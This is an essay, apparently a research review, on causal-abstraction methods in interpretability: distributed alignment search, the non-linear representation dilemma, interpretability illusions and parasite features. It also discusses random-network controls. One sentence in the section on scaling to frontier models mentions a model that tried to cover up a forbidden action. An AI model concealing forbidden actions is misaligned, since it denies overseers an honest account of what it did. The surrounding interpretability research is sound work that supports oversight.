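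This located the calculation but did not show whether the model was moving round a circle or adding numbers, since both combine a month with an offset. To tell them apart, Feucht and colleagues copied the result subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Across all the month prompts, it gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never gave a month. Prompts with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March but produced different numbers, a difference that a position on a circle of 12 could not have preserved.

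Swaps in the other direction turned sums into months, weekdays and hours at least 40% of the time. Some of the model's mistakes arose late in the process. For prompts it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the correct total in 63% of cases.

The model represents the total as a set of angles, like hands on clock faces with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 divisions. For a total of 14, the hand points to 4 on the face with ten divisions and to "even" on the face with two. Feucht and colleagues looked for feed-forward units in layer 18 whose outgoing weights point largely into the DAS subspace for the total, and found 28, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other feed-forward units to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups, one for each clock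 face. A variable can therefore be spread over the residual stream even when a few units with identifiable functions write it there.

Probes trained only on plain sums also gave directions that steered the answers about months, weekdays and hours. This steering worked better than Xun's, but it required making the clock-face signals ten times their normal size. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, caution that activations outside their natural range can trigger pathways that are normally inactive. The swaps between tasks are therefore stronger evidence than the steering. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

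### How far this is from the strongest models

The language models in these studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024. Outsiders cannot run DAS on the leading closed models of late 2026, because the method needs access to activations and gradients. The developers of those models could, and size alone would not prevent it, because only the first k rows of R affect the swap. Eight dimensions of a 4,096-unit vector therefore require 32,768 numbers rather than 16.8 million. The search over layers and positions takes more compute, but PLOT shows that a first pass requiring little compute can shorten it.

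The difference in tasks is a bigger obstacle. All of these tasks have short answers that a program can check, and people already know at least one way to solve each of them. When Anthropic's interpretability team asks why a model tried to cover up a forbidden action, it has no standard algorithm to compare the model with, and the behaviour may extend over many steps. None of the results here show that DAS would work in such a case.

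### The hypothesis has to come first

DAS can find where a network represents a variable, but the researcher has to propose the variable and say what changing it should do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could find only the causal models they thought to test. If all four had failed, Alpaca might still have been using a different one. A failure could also mean that the variable was present in a form that no rotation can isolate.

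Muratore and Mathis reduce what the researcher must supply to a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, since IIA compares only final answers. For multiple choice, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. The training targets come from the network's own probabilities for the listed answers, rescaled to sum to 100%. If the network gives 70% to the second label and 5% to each of the others, the target is about 82% for the second position and 6% for each of the rest.

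This method needs no correct answers, so it can also locate a variable on questions the network gets wrong. On science questions, the resulting subspace tracked the network's own answers better than one trained on the correct answers. But the list and the rule still amount to a small causal hypothesis. To find the carried one in addition, for example, the researcher must list the sum with the carry and the sum without it, which requires solving the problem.

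Sparse autoencoders yield candidate features without any such hypothesis, as do Shafran and colleagues' regions. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers use to trace how features influence each other and the output on a given prompt, do not need one in advance either. This helps when nobody knows what a network is computing. But researchers still have to work out what the features stand for. To test whether a group of features carries a particular variable, they must also specify what swapping those features should do. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues needed a high-level model to select autoencoder features. Chang and colleagues suggest using PLOT to match high-level variables to the nodes of an attribution graph. This would combine the two approaches, but a person would still have to write the causal model first.

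## Can any algorithm be matched to any network if the mapping is flexible enough?

In principle it can, under fairly mild conditions. DAS looks for a variable by rotating a layer's activation vector, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. The alignment map, which matches parts of the activations to variables, could use any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any such function is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of practically every network that solves the task. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% would then be no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

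Some networks represent variables in ways that no rotation can isolate, which gives researchers a reason to want more flexible maps. For example, small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols can represent each symbol by a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence by the vector's length. Researchers may miss such variables if they allow only rotations, but if they allow every map, they will find any variable they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose an intermediate level of flexibility.

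### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended.
2. No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that produces it without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a separate unit for each variable, in a suitable order, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
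5. The network solves the task on every input.

Texts and digital images meet the first assumption. For the second, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights gives different activations for different inputs with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice. The fifth assumption limits the theorem to networks that already give the right answers.

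The hand-built parity network that compares bits in pairs violates the second assumption, which is why we could rule out the crossed-pairs model for every choice of its hidden units, and a more flexible map would not change that result. Lost information can permanently rule out an algorithm, but trained networks seem to lose very little information completely.

### How the map can do the network's work

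Suppose another parity network has a layer in which each of the 16 inputs gives a different activation vector. We can make this layer pass the test for C, the crossed-pairs variable that compares X1 with X3, however the network computes parity.

We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their bits as a binary number. The map sends the activation vector for input n to the coordinates (n, n). We declare that the first coordinate carries C, which is true in a sense, because n determines all four bits and therefore C.

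If the base is 0, 0, 0, 1 (number 1) and the source is 1, 0, 1, 1 (number 11), swapping the first coordinate gives (11, 1). The map must turn this pair back into an activation vector before the network can continue. No ordinary run produces (11, 1), so we are free to choose the vector. The crossed-pairs model predicts 0 for this swap, so we choose a vector from which the rest of the network outputs 0. We do the same for all 240 pairs of different inputs, using a new vector each time so that the map stays reversible. In the other 16 pairs, the base and the source are the same, so the swap changes nothing, and the output is correct because the network solves the task. The network therefore matches the crossed-pairs model on all 256 pairs, which gives an IIA of 100%.

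The 240 choices are a table of the crossed-pairs model's predictions. The network contributes only a record of the input and some way of producing each answer. We could get 100% for the adjacent-pairs model or the counting model by filling in the table differently.

The full proof extends this to infinitely many inputs and to algorithms with several variables. There are always enough vectors to choose from, because if a vector clearly produces an answer, all the vectors close enough to it produce the same answer. For an algorithm whose variables sit in different layers, the proof builds the map layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to record the input and any earlier swaps.

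### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it does, using three kinds of map: one that only selects units, the orthogonal map of DAS, and a reversible neural network. Each step of a reversible network uses one half of the vector to compute an amount to add to the other half, so subtracting that amount undoes the step.

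They began with the task on which Geiger and colleagues had first tried DAS. The network is given two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The trained network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. With the orthogonal map, IIA for the two equality relations fell substantially by the third layer, which could suggest that the network had finished using them. With the reversible network as the map, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

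IIA stayed at about 50% with every map for the hypothesis that the network copies the first object and works out the rest in a single step. Follow-up experiments suggest that this happened because the map was too small, rather than because the test had correctly ruled out the hypothesis. When the reversible network used as the map was fitted to only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on them, but when fitted to the usual 1.28 million, it did not exceed 55% even on its own training data. The activations still identified the first object, but inputs with the same two equality relations had become very hard to tell apart.

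In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use one of two algorithms, so they knew which one was correct. The task involved three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one outer pair did too. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and answers yes if both are true. The other checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers yes if either is true. With simple maps at the trained layer, each network scored 100% for its own algorithm and about 65% or 75% for the other. With the reversible network as the map, both algorithms scored at or near 100% on both networks. This is more damaging than the results on untrained networks, because the correct algorithm could be identified with simple maps but no longer with the more flexible one.

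The last experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to work out who receives an object, as in the example of Mary and John. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger language models learn this task, yet the reversible network reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. Its IIA was lower on the two smaller models after full training, possibly because their activations had become too similar for the map to separate.

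The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the start of training. The orthogonal map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify concluding from this that the model represents the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. The orthogonal map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so this map too may be partly learning the task.

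A network that cannot do a task can still score at or near 100% when the experimenter draws pairs from a large set of prompts. A swap between identical inputs leaves the network's wrong answer in place, but the base and the source are almost never identical, so these failures hardly affect the average. Checking that the network can do the task rules out this kind of misleading score, but it doesn't help with the three-pairs networks, which were over 99.9% accurate.

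### New names and new inputs

The prompts in the main Pythia experiment differed between training and testing, but the names in them overlapped. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely new names, they could no longer find a map that worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even using a reversible network with 16 layers. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100% and the orthogonal map did reasonably well.

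This weakens the worry considerably. A lookup table for familiar names is useless for unfamiliar ones, but if a trained model handles any name in the same way, the map can use that general mechanism. Testing on new kinds of input therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which IIA on familiar names could not do.

It is less clear whether the same test can distinguish two algorithms in a model that has learned the task. In the three-pairs experiment, the wrong algorithm passed even though the test swaps used new random objects. Those objects came from the same distribution as the training objects, so the test was easier than one that changes the names. Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on the name task, so we don't know whether a wrong alternative would have passed with new names.

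Even with the simplest possible map, an incorrect high-level model can pass every test if the set of inputs is too restricted. Suppose a network copies X1 into a hidden unit, copies the hidden unit into the output, and ignores X2. If X1 and X2 are equal in every example, a high-level model that copies X2 to the output passes every test. But when X1 is 1 and X2 is 0, that model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

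One response is to accept the explanation as long as it states the condition that X1 equals X2. This is enough for predicting the network's answers when the condition holds. But someone who tried to change the output by disconnecting X2 would fail, even if every input had met the condition until then. More generally, for any finite set of tested inputs, we can construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently elsewhere. Tests on those inputs therefore can't guarantee that an explanation holds for other inputs without some assumption about the network. Claims about what a network implements should at least specify the inputs they cover.

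### Many explanations for one small network

Several explanations can also fit when the experimenter tests every input and looks only at groups of units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

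They considered two algorithms for this network. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, and accepts either case. They searched for groups of units, and ranges of activation within them, that could represent each intermediate variable. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

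The reverse approach first finds a circuit (a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is deleted) and then interprets its units as logic gates. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely. By analogy, explanations of this network are not identifiable under either method. The problem grew quickly with size, as the median counts show.

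| Search method | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an algorithm, then find a place for it | 8 | 3,700 |
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

These totals overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two different places as two incompatible explanations. If two units carry the same value, either is a reasonable place to find it. The more serious result is that two different algorithms can both score 100%.

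Harder training seems to reduce the number of possible explanations. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. A large language model has to do far more with its units, so it may be more constrained than these networks, but nobody can list all its possible explanations to check. A network somewhat larger than the logic networks, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

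Choosing the simplest explanation could not single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in enforcing the full definition of causal abstraction, which IIA checks only in part, and in requiring researchers to justify whatever they leave out.

### Random networks as a control

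Much the same group drew a broader lesson in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some were bound to look significant by chance.

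To produce a similar result in AI, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. This is probably because even random weights give different words different activations, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

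Their first recommendation is to repeat every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and treat the result as the null hypothesis, the outcome to expect if training had contributed nothing. When they did this for probing, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. The test of Boundless DAS on a LLaMA with random weights was a control of this kind. For Sutter's reversible networks, the control would show that an IIA of 100% on familiar names is uninformative, because the untrained model also reaches 100%.

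Méloux and colleagues rightly call this control a very low bar. It can show that a result depends on training, but not that the explanation is correct. In the three-pairs experiment, the wrong algorithm scored near 100% on a network that had learned a different one, and a comparison with random weights would not have revealed which algorithm the network had learned.

Statistical correction could remove the false brain activity found in scans of a dead salmon. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because the measurements often do not determine a unique explanation, however many researchers collect. It proposes that a study should specify in advance which causal questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are admissible, and how to measure errors. The best explanation is then a matter of fact, and researchers can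 ask whether it is unique and how uncertain their estimate of it is. If the admissible class is too broad for the questions asked, as in the extreme case of an unrestricted alignment map, many explanations will tie for best.

### An older argument about computation

Philosophers debated a version of this problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever its successive states correspond to the program's, then almost anything runs almost any program, given enough freedom in choosing the correspondence. David Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts that correspond to the program's parts, and that these must influence each other in the same way the program's parts do, including in circumstances that never occur.

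In the philosophical paper that gives the hand-built parity network, Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem holds even under this stricter requirement, because the maps in its proof respect the parts of the algorithm and correctly predict the effects of interventions. The result is trivial because there is no limit on how the network may be divided into parts.

They give a small example of how odd such a division can be. A device computes whether four bits, X1 to X4, contain an even number of ones. One internal variable, D1, compares X1 with X2. Another, D2, computes the final answer from all four bits, and the output copies D2. No variable in the device compares X3 with X4, but we can calculate the result of that comparison from D1 and D2. If we take D1 and this calculated value as our variables, the adjacent-pairs model is a perfect abstraction of the device.

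But to intervene on the first comparison while leaving the second alone, we must fix D1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that uses the new value, because D1 has no effect on D2 in the device. The intervention therefore adds a step of the algorithm that the device never performs.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this device uses the adjacent-pairs algorithm in a minimal sense, though many people would say it doesn't really use it. If the purpose of a causal explanation is to support control and say what would happen under interventions, they see nothing wrong with this one, since the high-level model predicts every result. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

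A good explanation, on their account, should also help people predict what the system will do in new circumstances, such as on untried inputs or after further training. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and can judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. We explain this by saying that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we learn that the internal variable did not represent sameness in general. A map that is only a lookup table for known inputs supports no such prediction. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped to predict whether a model would handle variations on a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

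Under this reply, it remains mathematically true that causal abstraction with unrestricted maps does not single out an algorithm, and the missing constraint is meant to come from what we want explanations to do. That seems right to me as a standard, but the experimenter still has to decide which new inputs to test and how much success on them is enough. Geiger and colleagues expect the best restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, so linear maps are a reasonable place to start with such models.

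Their reassurance that the maps are hard to learn is less persuasive. They write that reversible networks with many layers could not learn them, but this was true only of the hypothesis about copying the first object. For most of the other hypotheses that Sutter and colleagues tested, ordinary training found a map that worked on new swaps.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless?

Mixing variables together may be more of a danger than non-linearity itself. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a representation already divided into blocks of coordinates, where each block stands for one concept and the high-level model is an exact abstraction. They ask how much the coordinates can change without disturbing this correspondence.

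Their theorem shows that a reversible change preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it consists of reversible changes within blocks, however non-linear, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. Preserving the abstractions also requires keeping track of where each block's coordinates went.

An example with two bits, X1 and X2, each representing its own concept, shows what goes wrong outside this class. If we replace X1 with a new coordinate Y1 that is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 otherwise, and keep X2 as Y2, no information is lost. But setting X1 to 0 now means setting Y1 to the current value of Y2 rather than to a constant. Recovering the first concept also takes both coordinates, so the concepts are no longer in separate coordinates. Some mixtures still preserve a particular abstraction, for instance when the added quantity cancels out, but this is not guaranteed.

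The result is useful because some methods can recover blocks without recovering the coordinates inside them, a property called block identifiability. One such method trains an additive decoder, a network that reconstructs the data by passing each block through its own branch and adding up the outputs. Under certain assumptions, two separately trained models of this kind must learn the same blocks, up to their order and a reversible change within each. The theorem then implies that an intervention on a whole block has the same high-level meaning in both models, while an intervention on a single coordinate within a block may not.

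Zaghw and colleagues illustrated this on artificial data with two blocks of two coordinates each. They trained a reference model and ten others, and kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately. They chose edits in the reference model that should change one known factor and leave the rest alone, then translated the edits into those four models. The normalised error, measured against the exact result of changing that factor, was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

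The experiment favoured the method because the decoder had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data, and because the researchers used examples with known factor values to match blocks to concepts. The theorem also takes the blocks and the abstraction as given. Someone studying a language model could use it to determine which changes of coordinates are safe once the right blocks are known, but finding those blocks is the problem that DAS and its more flexible successors are meant to solve.

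## Can a simple mapping pass the test for the wrong reason?

A simple mapping can pass the test for the wrong reason. Limiting the alignment map to rotations prevents the most extreme false results, because a rotation cannot encode the lookup tables behind the non-linear dilemma. But a swap along a rotated axis changes several units at once. If two inputs differ along a direction that has no effect on the answer, the swap can turn that difference into a change along a direction that does affect it. The network then gives the answer that the high-level model predicts, but by a route it never uses in normal operation.

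### Two directions and their diagonal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a result an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

H1 = x

H2 = 0

H3 = x

Y = 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3

H3 copies the input to the output. H1 varies with the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. H2 would affect the output if it varied, but it is 0 on every input. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden units are 1, 0, 1 on the base and 5, 0, 5 on the source, and a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

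| Part taken from the source | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The diagonal of H1 and H2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction that gives H1 and H2 equal weight, (H1 + H2)/√2. Its value is 1/√2 on the base and 5/√2 on the source. To raise it by 4/√2 without changing anything perpendicular to it, the swap adds 2 to both H1 and H2. The change in H1 has no effect, and the change in H2 adds 4 to the output. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, just like H3. Distributed alignment search (DAS) selects directions by the results of swaps, so it could return either one.

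Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of working out that John gave the drink to Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record in the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups and contributes almost nothing. It has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later.

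The researchers used DAS to find one direction in these hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each swap used two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and a successful swap made the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed (a value above 100% means the preference reversed) and how often the answer changed.

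| What the swap replaced | Preference removed (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the feed-forward units | −8 | 0.0 |
| The direction found in them | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| That direction, without its component that affects nothing | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| The direction found in it | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| That direction, without its component that the main name-copying heads do not use | 127.5 | 63.1 |

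Intervening on the direction in the feed-forward units removed almost half of the preference, although replacing all of those units slightly strengthened it. Removing the component of the direction that affects nothing also eliminated most of the intervention's effect. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect in both comparisons. Overfitting does not explain the difference, because the test prompts had new names, places and sentence patterns.

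Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights contains no learned information about names, but it still receives the record of their order from the residual stream, and its outputs can alter that record. The researchers therefore expect such directions in most feed-forward layers between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream.

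They also considered a more charitable reading, in which the layer contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel each other out, and the swap changes only one of them. They could not rule this out but thought it unlikely. The cancellation would have to be almost exact, and it would have to happen in layer after layer, since these directions seem to exist wherever the geometry allows.

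### Is it wrong to use a direction that has no effect?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a representation is not flawed just because part of it has no effect. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, some of which later layers ignore. A faithful representation will usually extend into the ignored directions too.

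Their example is H3, the unit that really does the copying. We can split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a component that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we use only the remainder, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so it makes only 20% of the intended change. So the test that counted against the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 seems to reject the right answer here.

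The 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as an ordinary swap requires, the output is 5 again, but the diagonal then passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as H3. So the test cannot separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, whether or not we rescale. This arithmetic does not apply to GPT-2's feed-forward layer, because that layer has 768 outputs rather than one.

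Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with the toy example, which is that nothing in the mathematics makes the original axes the right ones. If we describe the three units by different axes, the roles reverse, so that (H1 + H2)/√2 carries the input, (H2 + H3 − H1)/√3 is always 0, and (H2 − H1 − 2·H3)/√6 has no effect on the output. In GPT-2, a similar change of axes would have to mix feed-forward units with the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues argue that these parts do different enough jobs to count as separate.

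Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments found anything that needs explaining. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets more than 90% right, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues would rather measure the change in the model's preference for the right name, because several components often contribute to one answer, and three that each remove half of the preference would together reverse it. But by this measure, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 also removes half of the preference.

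In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed where the model placed the Eiffel Tower. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that the result shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer.

The two groups agree on the main facts about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward units, and both groups conclude that name order is recorded in the residual stream and not in the feed-forward units. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 published version of the paper it criticises. The groups still disagree about whether an explanation is unfaithful if it relies on a direction that has no effect. I think Wu and colleagues are right that this alone does not make it unfaithful,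 but that does not explain what is wrong with the diagonal.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Parasite Features* that the diagonal is unfaithful because it joins two directions that have no causal relation in the network's own computation. In their view, it is secondary whether one of the directions has no effect at all.

Their thought experiment uses English verbs, which agree with the number of their subject but not its gender. A competent language model therefore continues both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" with "is". If someone proposes a high-level model in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are", a good test should not confirm it.

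Now suppose we add a unit to the language model that is −1 for male subjects and +1 for female ones. The unit has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose also that another direction controls the verb, which is plural when the value along that direction is positive. This value is −0.5 for all singular subjects, so the man's sentence is at (−1, −0.5) and the woman's at (1, −0.5). A swap along the diagonal from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both coordinates and gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes "are". The subject's gender now appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

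Real networks do not need the extra unit, because they already represent many properties that a given task does not use. Sutter and colleagues call a direction discriminative if it separates inputs by some feature, and steering if moving along it changes the output predictably. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses a discriminative direction to push activations along a causally independent steering direction.

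Their main theorem gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can always do this:

1. A steering direction exists. The output is of one kind when the activation's value along it is above a threshold s, and of the other kind when the value is below −s.
2. A discriminative direction exists. Inputs with the feature have values along it above a threshold d, and inputs without the feature have values below −d.
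3. The two directions are not parallel, and the inputs are well enough separated that

gap / spread > (max + s) / (2d)

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any natural activation and a steering threshold, "max" is the furthest any natural activation extends along the steering direction, and "spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

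The third condition ensures that the map can amplify by a suitable amount. The map moves an activation λ units along the steering direction for every unit of difference along the discriminative direction. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2d, and a move of max + s is always enough to change the output, so λ must be at least (max + s)/(2d). Inputs from the same class differ by at most the spread, and their outputs should stay the same, so λ must be less than gap/spread. The condition is that the first limit is below the second. For example, if d is 1, s is 0.5, max is 2.5, the gap is 1 and the spread is 0.2, any λ between 1.5 and 5 will work.

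None of the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions. However, the theorem also depends on the unlisted assumption that the network already gives the high-level model's answers on ordinary inputs. A swap between two copies of the woman's sentence changes nothing, so the verb stays "is", but the proposed high-level model predicts "are". The gender example can therefore pass on swaps between male and female subjects, but not on every pair. Llama adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so that task comes much closer to meeting the assumption.

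A second theorem covers rotations, which cannot amplify. The discriminative direction must therefore separate the classes by more than the steering direction's natural range (d > max + s), and the inputs within each class must lie close together along both directions. These conditions are stricter, but ordinary DAS can still find parasite features in a network that meets them.

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender hypothesis with plain rotations and with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the whole activation vector, stretches the plane of the first two coordinates and then swaps one of them. They measured how much a swap increased the odds of the verb form that the false hypothesis predicted. In Qwen2-1.5B, the odds rose by a factor of up to about 17 with the stretch and about 8 with a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors for the two maps were about 12 and 13. Swapping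 the real number of the subject in Pythia-1B raised the odds by a factor of about 74. The effect for gender was weaker, but someone who didn't know how English verbs work could easily have accepted the false hypothesis.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of sentences, such as one describing a meal as pleasant and satisfying. The map used the topic, food or entertainment, to control whether the model answered "positive" or "negative". With words that had not appeared in training, swaps between topics made the intended answer 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

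### The carried one

A mapping that passes the test for the wrong reason is more likely to mislead when the hypothesis is plausible than when it is absurd, like the claims that gender controls verb number or that food is negative. Sutter and colleagues found such a mapping for a plausible hypothesis in a test from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The hypothesis is that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones digits, carrying a one if the sum exceeds 9, and adding the carry to the tens digits. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

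Rotations had failed to find this variable, but after adding the stretch, the swap succeeded at least 96.6% of the time at layer 20 on sums outside the training set. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that Llama stores the carried 1 at that layer.

The researchers then mapped the plane containing the swapped coordinate by moving the activation of a randomly selected sum to points across it and recording how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry form two separate clusters, but both lie in a region where the answer stays the same. If this plane stored the carry, moving a sum without a carry into the carry cluster should add 10 to the answer, but the answer doesn't change. The successful swaps replace only one of the two coordinates, which moves activations outside both clusters, further along a perpendicular direction, into regions that add or subtract 10. When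 the researchers mapped genuine subject-verb number agreement in Pythia-1B the same way, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produce their own verb forms.

They also tried removing the plane from Llama's activations altogether.

| Activations at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.1 |
| Without the plane that the map found | 98.8 |
| Without a random plane (ten trials) | 99.12 ± 0.13 |

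If digits are equally common, 45% of two-digit sums need a carry, so accuracy would drop much further if the model needed the carry and had lost its only record of it. Changing the plane is therefore enough to change the model's answers, but the model apparently does not need the plane to produce them. The drop is slightly larger than the variation between random planes, so the plane may matter a little. Sutter and colleagues also caution that when researchers remove a component of a language model, other parts can take over its function. They therefore describe the small drop as strong evidence, rather than proof, that Llama does not use the plane.

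In a third experiment, which is harder to explain away, the researchers trained the map to use the same difference between carrying and non-carrying sums to change the answer by a number other than 10. It worked for every number from 1 to 9, again at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying a one never adds 3 to a sum, yet the map could be trained to make that change too, so its success with 10 is no reason to think that the map identifies the carry.

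The choice of layer fits this conclusion. In the study of months and weekdays, Feucht and colleagues traced addition in the same model to layer 18. By layer 20 the total is probably already available, so a separate carry would serve no purpose. Llama may still represent the carry somewhere else, or in a form that linear maps cannot isolate.

The definition of a parasite feature is partly informal, because it depends on two directions being causally independent, which Sutter and colleagues do not define exactly. They offer two signs of causal independence: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one does not affect what the other does. The first sign clearly applies to gender and verb number. It does not apply to the carried 1, which adds 10 in ordinary arithmetic, so that case depends on the map, the removal and the other nine numbers.

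### Activations that a network never produces

An ordinary interchange intervention takes every value from a real input, but the combination of values may be new. In the parity network, for example, swapping P1 alone can make P1 and P2 both 1, which no real input does.

Grant and colleagues use a circle to show how general this is. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the base is at (0, r) and the source is at (r, 0), both on the disc's edge. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √2 r. Rotating the axes first does not help, since a disc has the same shape in all directions. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes guarantees that every swap stays inside.

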